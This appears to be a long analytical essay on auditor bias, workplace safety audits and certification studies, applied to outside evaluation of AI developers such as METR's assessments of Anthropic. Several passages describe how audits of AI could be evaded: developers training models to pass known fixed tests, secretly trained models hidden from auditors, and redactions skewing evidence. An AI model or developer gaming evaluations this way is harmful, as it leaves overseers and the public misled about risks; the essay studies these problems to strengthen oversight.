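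The client was imaginary, so the auditors had nothing to gain by pleasing it. They also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Moore and colleagues also had some auditors work out the right figures before judging the company's, and others do so afterwards. The order made no significant difference. In AI, evaluators such as METR have reviewed risk assessments that developers wrote themselves. An obvious safeguard is to have the reviewer reach a view before reading the developer's, so the experiment's result is discouraging.

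These results don't show whether an auditor believes the favourable verdict or is just being obliging. To test this, Moore and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers who weren't auditors. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated the sale of a small internet company. After advising their clients, the advisers wrote down what they thought the company was really worth, and only the experimenter saw these figures. An adviser earned an extra $3 for an estimate within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight professors.

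In the first of these experiments, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, although both groups had read the same documents and were offered a bonus for accuracy. Some advisers received a flat fee, some a payment tied to the sale price, and some the prospect of more work from their client. The method of payment had no significant effect on the private estimates. Even advisers on a flat fee, who had nothing to gain from a biased figure, gave estimates that favoured their own side.

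The other experiment paid everyone a flat fee and varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some never met them, while others spent a few minutes chatting with them about home towns and hobbies. The two sides' private estimates again differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, but how well advisers knew their clients had no significant effect.

Advisers knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by about $1.1 million, but those estimates were about $2.4 million above the professors' figure. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.6 million, but they were $2.6 million below the professors' figure. When offered a bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors', 57% of advisers took it, though only 25% of the estimates were that close.

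If auditing works this way, heavier penalties will have less effect than the simple incentive model predicts, because a biased auditor doesn't think there is anything to conceal.

### Objections to the bias experiments

The laboratory experiments had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and condition, so they could easily have missed a real effect of pay or friendship. An adviser in a negotiation is also supposed to take sides, unlike an auditor. The study of professional auditors avoids that problem, but it found a smaller effect, and auditors hired by the company still rejected its accounting 71% of the time. These results fall far short of showing that impartial auditing is impossible.

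None of the participants could be punished for a wrong judgment, whereas real auditors face lawsuits. Moore and colleagues accept that this is perhaps the most serious limit on their results. But they argue that legal penalties are distant and uncertain, while the client's displeasure is immediate, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two pressures cancelled out exactly.

*An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King, 2000) raises a different objection. Auditors belong to teams, firms and a profession, and their colleagues' opinions of them may counteract the client's influence. King paired 44 students playing managers with 44 playing auditors. Each manager chose how much of an investor's money to steal, and the auditor guessed how much. Auditors who expected less theft ran cheaper and weaker audits. Under King's formula, the chance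 of catching the manager rose from 29% when the auditor expected the lowest level of theft to 53% when the auditor expected the highest.

In one experiment, some managers could send their auditors reassuring messages and reveal how much they had stolen in the early rounds. The messages were not binding, and a manager could behave well early on to gain trust. Auditors still trusted these managers more, and the managers exploited that trust by stealing more. In another version, the auditors met during the instructions and learned that whoever had the highest damages would be identified to the rest of the group. The extra trust disappeared under this social pressure, even though the auditors' pay was unchanged.

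King concluded that group loyalty can neutralise self-serving bias, and recommended that accounting firms build cohesive audit teams. But group pressure also made auditors more suspicious of managers who had sent no messages, so it may have made every judgement more cautious rather than correcting the biased ones. Group pressure also helps only if team members admire strictness, and would make audits worse in a firm where colleagues admire whoever keeps the biggest client.

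These experiments make it likely that auditors lean towards whoever hired them when the rules are unclear. They don't reliably show how large the effect would be in a factory or an AI company, and King's result suggests that the effect depends a good deal on whom auditors feel they answer to.

### What safety audits end up checking

Many of the mistakes workplace auditors make have little to do with wanting to please a client. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (Blewett and O'Keeffe, 2011) lists the failures of workplace safety audits in Australia.

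An audit can miss unsafe practices when workers take no part in it. The people who clear jams in a machine know whether anyone cuts the power first, but an auditor who spends the day with managers and files won't hear it from them. Paperwork that a company produces for the audit can also mislead the auditor. For example, a supervisor might fill in three months of missing inspection forms the night before, which record a procedure that no one followed.

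Chasing the score is a related problem. Suppose an audit has ten equally weighted sections and a pass mark of 80%. A plant could score zero on machine guarding and 95% on everything else, and still pass with 85.5%. Managers whose bonuses depend on the total will also look for the easiest points, which are usually for documentation.

Blewett and O'Keeffe also found confusion over the criteria. A company can follow its own procedures while breaking the law, so a reader needs to know whether the auditor tested compliance with the procedures or with the law. Finally, they complain that auditors lack independence or skill. In *Twice as likely to die*, a review of safety auditing in New Zealand, Wassenaar (2024) adds that experienced auditors are scarce there and that keeping auditing separate from consulting may be difficult in such a small country. The title refers to New Zealand's rate of deaths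 at work, which is about twice Australia's, though a difference between countries can't show how much audits are to blame.

In *Audit masquerade* (2024), the safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 corrective actions that auditors had told companies to take. Many were administrative. Hutchinson discussed the results on the podcast The Safety of Work, and the podcast's notes describe only a weak connection between audits and improvements in physical safety. An audit can "fail silently". If a company closes 20 findings about out-of-date forms, its directors may see how much work was done and feel reassured, even though a press still has no guard.

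When Bateman put this research to the online forum of *Safeguard*, a New Zealand safety magazine, several practitioners objected that it judged audits by the wrong test, because an audit compares a sample with a standard and isn't meant to pick up the weak signals that come before a disaster. Another contributor, whose experience included a death at work, thought Hutchinson was right. A forum thread is limited evidence, but the objection is a fair account of what many auditors believe they are selling. The objection doesn't help a buyer or director who takes "certified" to mean "safe".

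Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) also searched 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what an audit could have done but didn't, and sorted them into nine kinds of failure. Investigators write such reports knowing the outcome, which makes missed clues look obvious. In *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?*, Le Coze and Dupré name this "retrospective fallacy" as one reason the debate over whether complex systems make accidents inevitable remains unsettled. Accident reports also leave out the plants where equally poor audits preceded no accident. The reports are better evidence of what investigators expect from audits than of how often audits fail.

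### The same factory, a different auditor

If audits recorded only facts, a factory's results would depend little on which auditor it got. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) tested this in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, using nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers around the world.

| Feature of the audit | Auditors reported fewer violations when |
|---|---|
| Training | The team had less of it |
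| Experience | The team had less of it |
| Make-up of the team | All its members were men |
| Past visits | A member had audited the factory before |
| Payment | The supplier paid, rather than the buyer |

The results for training and experience suggest that auditors miss many violations because they lack skill. The team's gender mix may matter because many garment workers are women, who may speak more freely about harassment to a female auditor, although mixed teams may differ in other ways.

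Moral seduction could explain the effect of past visits, but so could familiarity. Someone who has seen a blocked corridor twice may stop noticing it, just as the people who work there have. This risk conflicts with the case for giving auditors several years to learn a complicated client such as an AI developer. An audit firm could get some fresh attention and keep some knowledge of the client by replacing part of the team each year.

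The effect of payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, but the evidence is weaker. Suppliers were not randomly assigned to pay for their own audits, so those that paid may have differed from the rest. No one repeated the audits to establish the true number of violations either. A longer list could in principle come from a fussier auditor rather than a better one, though even then a factory's result would have depended partly on which auditor inspected it.

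### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers matters such as health and safety, child labour and working hours. RINA had subcontracted the audit to a local firm. The standard belongs to Social Accountability International, a non-profit in New York. The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount clothing chain.

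Many workers died because they couldn't get out. Iron bars covered the windows, and survivors described locked exits. The factory also had a mezzanine, an extra floor between two others, made of wood that burned easily.

An inspector could have seen most of this without any special judgement. An honest auditor might still have found every exit open, because a manager can unlock a door on the morning of an audit and lock it again that evening, but bars and a wooden floor are harder to hide. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, later built a computer reconstruction of the fire for lawyers supporting the victims' families. The group concluded that proper safety measures could have saved many of the people who died.

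Three later proceedings ended without a ruling on whether the audit had been careless. In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire in an extortion plot and sentenced them to death, but the building needed adequate escape routes however a fire started. Survivors and relatives also sued KiK in Germany, where a Dortmund court dismissed the case in 2019 because the time limit for claims had passed. KiK had agreed in 2016 to pay a further $5.15 million to the victims and their families. A complaint against RINA, which denied responsibility, went to the Italian government office that handles disputes under international guidelines for companies, and ended without an agreement.

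The certificate could have been issued without any corruption, although the case is sometimes described as one of corruption. SA8000 covers many subjects, and a team with a few days on site has to divide its attention among them. A buyer in Germany couldn't tell from the certificate whether anyone had tried to open the doors.

### Why audits still need judgement

An auditor who relies only on a checklist can miss hazards its writers didn't think of. Suppose a warehouse starts charging lithium batteries beside its main exit. An old fire-safety checklist may not mention batteries, so an auditor who only ticks boxes will record that the exit is unlocked and well lit. An experienced auditor will notice that a battery fire could block it. Le Coze and Dupré argue more generally that methods of safety assessment need revising to reflect what researchers have learned about the complexity of technological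 disasters.

This argument is stronger for AI, because the systems change faster than committees can write standards. Tests written for a chatbot that only answers questions would not cover what the model does once a company gives it passwords and lets it run programs. Fixed tests are also easier to prepare for, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train the model to answer them well without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

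Auditors need judgement mainly to find hazards, but the harm in the cases above came from auditors using it to excuse hazards. An audit could therefore let the auditor report any danger, whether or not it is on the checklist, but not pass an item that failed a written test. This would produce some false alarms, but that seems less harmful than letting an auditor decide that barred windows are acceptable on the whole. The company should be able to publish its reply beside the finding.

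### Limiting the room for opinion

The most useful step is to fix the criteria before the audit begins. For a factory, that means writing down how many exits each floor needs and which doors the auditor will try. For an AI model, the auditor and developer would record the version under test, the tools it may use, the number of attempts, and the result that counts as a failure. Once the results are in, everyone knows which threshold would let the model pass, so it is much harder to choose one fairly. The developer shouldn't control the criteria, since it may already know where its model is weak.

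Fixed criteria reduce bias but don't remove it. In a 2002 article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore doubted that stricter accounting standards would help much. Their reason, as summarised by the Management And Accounting Web, was that even a little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement. They were also sceptical of making auditors disclose conflicts of interest, because readers can't work out how far to discount a report and auditors may become more biased after disclosing a conflict.

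An auditor can at least separate observations from conclusions. A reader can use "Three of four exits opened when tried at 2 p.m." even if they disagree with the auditor's verdict. The evidence should come from the work itself as well as from the files. Wassenaar, drawing on Hutchinson's research, recommends that auditors talk to groups of workers and watch them, then compare what they learn with the written procedures.

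Signing findings attaches an auditor's name to each judgement. King's experiment gives some reason to expect this to make auditors more careful, since they took more care when their colleagues might learn who had done worst. But if only the client sees the signature, signing could make an auditor more timid. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to people in their own firm.

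Teams should also record dissent. A junior auditor may think a fault is major, and the lead auditor may overrule that view, rightly or wrongly. If the report gives only the final grade, readers can't tell a close call from an obvious one. The record has to be kept where the lead can't edit it, because otherwise junior staff will learn to agree with the lead.

For an auditor's opinion, the closest equivalent to a backcheck is a second review. The second reviewer should examine the evidence before seeing the first auditor's verdict, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. Someone other than the audited company should choose the reviewer. A second review also shows how much the standard depends on personal judgment. If two competent auditors grade the same 50 findings separately and disagree on 20, the criteria need rewriting, regardless of which auditor was right. But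 a reviewer who works only from the file can't notice a locked door that the first auditor never tried, so some second reviews have to take place at the site or on the model itself.

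## What auditors may see and what they may publish

An auditor usually needs the audited company's permission to inspect a factory or test an AI model. The company can use its control over access to influence the report, even if it pays the auditor nothing. It can leave its worst building off the schedule, offer a visit in the quiet season, or hand over the files two days before the report is due. It can also show the auditor everything but forbid them to publish much of it.

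An audit report can mislead readers without containing anything false. For example, a report on three of a company's four buildings may be accurate in every line, but it will mislead a reader who doesn't know the fourth exists.

### What an unpaid evaluator can lose

An AI evaluator that refuses a fee can still lose access to the next model. Its researchers probably joined to study the most capable models, and its donors may give partly because it has access to them. If it loses that access, it may lose staff and grants too.

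METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option". If companies can leave quietly when the findings look bad, the ones that stay will look better than the industry as a whole. METR also sent participants a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval.

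METR accepts model access and free tokens from developers, but no cash. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies bill for use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. With that much money, it could buy tokens if a developer stopped providing them for free, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, can end METR's access at any time, and METR had only about 35 employees. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The money passed through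 a programme at the RAND Corporation, and Gyges can't prove that the grant-maker meant it for METR.

The funding trail is weak evidence that anyone influenced a result. The social ties seem more serious, because the bias experiments found that people favour their own side even when they gain nothing by it. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's work. In May 2026 it judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of a survey in the report (METR, 2026). Three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. Evaluators evidently don't always lose access when they criticise a company, although outsiders can't know whether METR softened anything to keep it.

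Developers have begun to set independence rules for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR could meet the financial condition and still struggle with the operational one, because only Anthropic can supply Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. The more obvious risk with Accenture is that it may do other business with Anthropic. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, but it too has relied on developers for early access.

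### Contracts and the AEF-1 standard

Most AI evaluators have the same access as the public, according to Brundage and colleagues. Those who get more usually get it under a private contract written for that one job. These contracts give the developer a large say in when the evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

Suppose a developer gives an outside evaluator a new model ten days before launch. Getting a model to show the most it can do takes practice, so the evaluator would need three weeks to find out whether this one can plan a serious cyberattack. The evaluator reports that it found no such ability in ten days. The developer then announces that outside experts tested the model and found no such ability. Both statements are true, but the result depends heavily on how little time the evaluator had.

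AEF-1, the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for access and transparency, along with the rules on payment and conflicts of interest described earlier. A shared minimum improves evaluators' bargaining position. If they all insist on the right to publish, a developer can't avoid that condition by switching to another evaluator, so an honest evaluator is less likely to lose the client. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can still choose an evaluator who hasn't adopted it, or use no evaluator at all.

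### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show which assumptions an audit's conclusion depends on. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor still takes on trust | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months with one system, mostly through its inputs and outputs, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Already possible |
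| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, a partial view of the system's internals, records of computing power, and interviews across the company | That the parts sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
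| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident records, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a method of cheating unknown to the people who designed the checks | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun a sample of the company's own tests, much like a backcheck, and could catch a company that reports only its best scores.

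Neither of these audits could rule out a model that the company had trained in secret. An AAL-3 auditor would look for signs of one in the company's records of computing power. Training a large model uses an enormous amount of computing power, so any that is unaccounted for might have gone to an undisclosed model. An AAL-4 auditor would also consider whether the company might have forged the records.

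In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible at the time. Their estimates of when each level could be reached assume that heavy investment starts soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing, and developers would probably find it harder to give auditors access than to pay them.

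### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up Anthropic's own research, which outsiders can't measure from released products. If AI helps to build its successors, each generation may arrive sooner and leave outsiders less time to find its dangers.

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR called its access "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access included forecasts for a model that Anthropic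 hadn't yet built.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records of how those models had scored. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A company with the same freedom could stop a check because it was going badly, but METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this one, so Anthropic's decision isn't evidence that the answer was embarrassing.

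The assessment resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length and its use of interviews and internal data. Unlike such an audit, it did not test the models directly. It also covered only one question, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. After October 2025 that score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval accounts only for errors in the models' individual scores. Other ways of doing the analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all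 developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best model inside the company had sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR sensibly treated the polls as very loose evidence, since a researcher who codes 12 times faster may still have to wait days for a training run.

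One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and received an offer but declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was a reasonable response, although a rule against such talks during an assessment would have been stronger.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended heavily on the removed information. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed what it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power) and details of bottlenecks.

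Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. According to an Associated Press story that Brinsa cites, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

This is a plausible safety argument. If a chart shows which change made research much quicker, rivals will copy the change and the whole industry will speed up. But the chart would also be worth a lot of money to them, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic decided what to remove for safety or for profit.

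### The August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

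The public sentence was defensible, since the private report's estimate of 1.97 is below 2. But many readers would have imagined something like 1.5, and the 0.03 gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Only someone with the private report could have noticed the problem, which is a good reason to give auditors access to private information even when they can't publish everything they find.

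In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, but METR published its disagreement more than three months after mid-July.

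### Reading a redacted assessment

Redactions can make the remaining evidence misleading. Suppose an auditor has 20 pieces of evidence, of which ten suggest that a company's research has sped up greatly and ten suggest that it hasn't. The company removes eight of the first ten and four of the second. Readers then see two pieces of evidence for a great speed-up and six against it, although the full evidence was evenly balanced. The company may not have intended to mislead anyone, because the details of a great speed-up may be the ones it most needs to keep from rivals.

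An auditor who has seen private data can reach a conclusion that deserves more weight than the published evidence alone would support, as long as the auditor was free to write it. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, so readers can infer that most of its team thought a doubling likely after seeing the private data. This doesn't show that the private evidence is strong. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

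Readers also can't find METR's mistakes in material they can't see. METR's own staff and Anthropic are best placed to correct them, but Anthropic has a stake in the findings. It isn't obvious which findings Anthropic would prefer, since evidence of rapid progress may please investors and alarm regulators.

In its spring risk report, METR used its own judgement about which redactions were important enough to mention, and it did not mention the removal of some interesting supporting details. A reader who sees no warning about redactions can therefore conclude that METR thought nothing essential was missing, but the companies may still have removed other details.

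### Announced visits and the right to enter

Factory auditors often announce their visits because the safety manager needs to be there, the files need to be ready, and the dangerous machine needs to be running. The company can also use the notice to put the machine's guard back on. If the guard is off on 40% of working days, an announced visit may never find it off, while one unannounced visit on a random day has a 40% chance, and three have a 78% chance of finding it off at least once.

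Surprise audits don't help much if workers are afraid to talk. A manager can tell them what to say, or send the people most likely to complain home for the day. Auditors can choose the names from the payroll themselves and hold interviews away from managers, in the workers' own language. They also need to interview enough people to protect those who report problems. If an auditor reports that the night shift skips a safety lock, the manager can more easily guess who said so after two interviews than after 20.

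Government inspectors can get access without the company's goodwill. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets them enter a workplace without delay at reasonable times and question workers in private. Anyone who gives unauthorised advance notice of an inspection can go to prison for up to six months. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that an employer may insist on a warrant, but then a judge decides whether the inspector may enter.

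METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's consent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that, under an arrangement that began in October, METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Because they are there every day, they see ordinary work as well as what the company prepares for visitors, which gives the arrangement some of the value of an unannounced visit. It also risks the familiarity that seems to make factory auditors less observant, and because the company supplies the laptops, it may be able to see which files the evaluators open.

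AI auditors can easily test a public product without notice by opening an ordinary customer account. They can then check whether the product behaves like the version the developer gave them. These accounts don't give access to models that only the developer's staff use, so auditors still need permission to test those.

### The companies' case for secrecy

Every outsider with access gives thieves another person to target. An AI model consists of files that someone could copy, and an evaluator's notes may describe weaknesses in its safeguards. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key that let them run up charges on public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses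 and spent more on security afterwards.

Developers also worry that an auditor who works for several of them will carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Fairness is also a concern, because a hasty auditor can publish an error that drives away a company's customers, and a developer that lets auditors in risks bad headlines that a more secretive rival avoids. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, but recommends them only "where appropriate", which leaves developers much discretion.

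Most of these concerns justify controlling how auditors work, but not refusing them access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They also want secure test environments in which the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't watch the tests. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a version of this, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The company can have a fixed period to correct factual errors, but no power over the conclusions.

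What the report may leave out is harder to settle, because someone has to decide which secrets are genuine. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. This is much better than leaving readers to guess whether the redactions are justified. According to a summary by UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their purpose and methods, and withhold only sensitive details such as data on weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. Commercial secrets lose their value as methods change, so a contract could require the company to release most redacted passages after a year or two unless it can justify withholding them.

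Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report, which the public wouldn't see, to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the unredacted METR assessment. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. For example, an auditor kept out of one building would report that the company hadn't shown the building to be safe, rather than leave the building out of the report.

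## Whether certified workplaces have fewer injuries

An auditor with full access, clear criteria and no ties to the company can still approve a workplace where people keep getting hurt. Researchers can test how well a certificate indicates safety by comparing injury records at certified and uncertified workplaces.

If certified workplaces have fewer injuries, one possible explanation is a selection effect, in which firms that were already safe are more likely to apply and pass. Another is that getting certified makes firms safer, for example because they repair their machine guards to prepare for the audit.

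A retailer choosing between two suppliers may not care whether certification makes firms safer or only picks out firms that were already safe, as long as the certified supplier is safer. The difference matters to an insurer that gives certified firms a discount. If certification only picks out safe firms, the discount goes to firms that would have been just as safe without it.

### Matching and difference-in-differences

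The cleanest test would be to choose at random which firms get certified, much as Duflo and colleagues chose which Gujarat plants got the new audit system. But safety certification is usually voluntary, so researchers have to use other methods.

One method is matching, which compares each certified firm with uncertified firms that are similar in industry, size and other traits. Without matching, a researcher might compare certified builders with uncertified accountants and mistake the greater danger of construction work for an effect of certification.

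The other is difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time. Suppose a group of plants has 5 injuries per 100 workers before certification and 4 afterwards. Over the same years, similar plants without a certificate go from 5 to 4.5. The certified plants would probably have reached 4.5 anyway, so the estimated effect of certification is only the fall from 4.5 to 4. Dividing 4 by 4.5 gives a rate ratio of 0.89, which means 11% fewer injuries than expected.

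This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate if neither had sought a certificate, and that can easily be wrong. A new owner who cares about safety might apply for certification and replace the old presses in the same year. A firm might also apply after an unusually bad year, and its injuries would then probably fall even if it changed nothing.

### OHSAS 18001 in the United States

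Until recently, the main international standard for managing workplace safety was OHSAS 18001, which dates from 1999. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They analyzed the data using matching and difference-in-differences.

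The study found that workplaces seeking certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced the total number of cases by an estimated 20%, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or do restricted work by 24%. These effects are large for a standard that only requires firms to adopt certain procedures.

Certifiers now use ISO 45001, which came out in 2018 and grew out of OHSAS 18001. Viswanathan and colleagues call their results promising for the new standard. That seems reasonable, but their data end two years before it came out, so they provide only indirect evidence for ISO 45001.

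### Weaker results from Spain and Iran

Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) reported much less favorable results for certification in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*. They used a Spanish government survey, published in 2010, in which interviewers asked managers at 5,147 firms about accidents in the previous two years. The survey counted 1,898 of these firms as certified.

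| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with time off work | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant in this simple comparison. Certified firms also had slightly fewer minor accidents after adjustment for industry and size. But certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents between firms.

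The fatality figures are weak evidence that certified firms are deadlier. Certified firms averaged about 13 times as many deaths per employee, but this average counts every firm equally, whatever its size. One death at a firm with five workers counts as 200 deaths per 1,000 workers, so five or six such deaths would be enough to produce the whole certified average. The excess also came largely from mining and manufacturing firms.

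*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) compared three certified manufacturers in Iran with three uncertified ones from 1999 to 2009. The six companies recorded 998 lost-time injuries. At one certified company, the average rate fell from 15.9 per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards. Rates at the other two certified companies barely changed, and the researchers found no overall effect.

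Even the success is hard to interpret, because that company's rate had already fallen from 20.3 to 15.9 in the three years before it was certified. Preparing for certification might explain some of that drop, but so might whatever else the managers were doing. The researchers also suspect that companies left some injuries out of their records, perhaps deliberately, especially after certification.

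Three certified companies are too few to detect an effect like the American one. One of them averaged about nine injuries a year, but its yearly count ranged from 3 to 18, so a 20% fall, or about two fewer injuries a year, would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation.

### Why the studies disagree

The Spanish researchers had data on each firm from only one point in time, so they couldn't see whether its accidents had fallen after certification. They mention a study by Abad and colleagues that followed 149 Spanish firms over time and found fewer accidents after certification. The findings therefore differ within Spain as well as between Spain and the United States.

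The studies' findings about which firms apply seem to conflict but can both be true. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certification was more common in dangerous industries, such as construction and metalworking, whereas the American researchers found that it attracted safer workplaces. Builders may be more likely than schools to want a safety certificate, and the safer builders may be more likely to get one. In the Spanish survey, certified construction firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified ones had 186, although the certified firms were also bigger.

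I would be wary of the Spanish data for another reason.

The survey counted 37% of the firms as certified, which seems high given that more than a quarter had fewer than ten workers. Interviewers checked managers' answers against outside records only when they could. If many managers wrongly reported having the certificate, the survey would greatly understate any real difference in injuries between certified and uncertified firms.

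Certification may also have a real effect in some firms but not in others. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues argue that many companies adopt safety standards mainly for their image and don't change how people work.

Liu and colleagues used matching and difference-in-differences to study a Pennsylvania programme that certified workplace safety committees. They found that injuries did not fall at firms that joined, relative to similar firms that didn't. This is a narrower test than the American study of OHSAS 18001, because a committee is only one part of a safety system.

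### Canada's Certificate of Recognition

The Certificate of Recognition (COR) began in Alberta's construction industry in the 1990s, and most Canadian provinces now have a version. COR is unusually useful for studying audits because its rules are public and its injury data cover thousands of firms.

An employer first joins a certifying partner, usually the safety association for its industry. Government of Alberta's *Get a Certificate of Recognition (COR)* tells employers to ask the partner for a list of qualified auditors, then select one and arrange the audit. In British Columbia, BCCSA, the certifying partner for construction, describes external auditors as independent consultants whom companies choose and pay, and recommends getting quotes and references before choosing one. Under COR, the company therefore pays its auditor but can choose only from an approved list.

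The auditor interviews employees at all levels, reads documents and observes the work. To pass, the company needs at least 80% overall and 50% in each element of the audit. The 50% minimum stops a plant from passing with a zero for machine guarding. But if there were ten equally weighted elements, a plant could still pass with 50% on guarding and 84% on everything else, which averages 80.6%.

A BCCSA company that scores between 70% and 79%, or fails a single element, can have just the weak elements audited again within 90 days. A company that scores below 70% has to repeat the whole audit.

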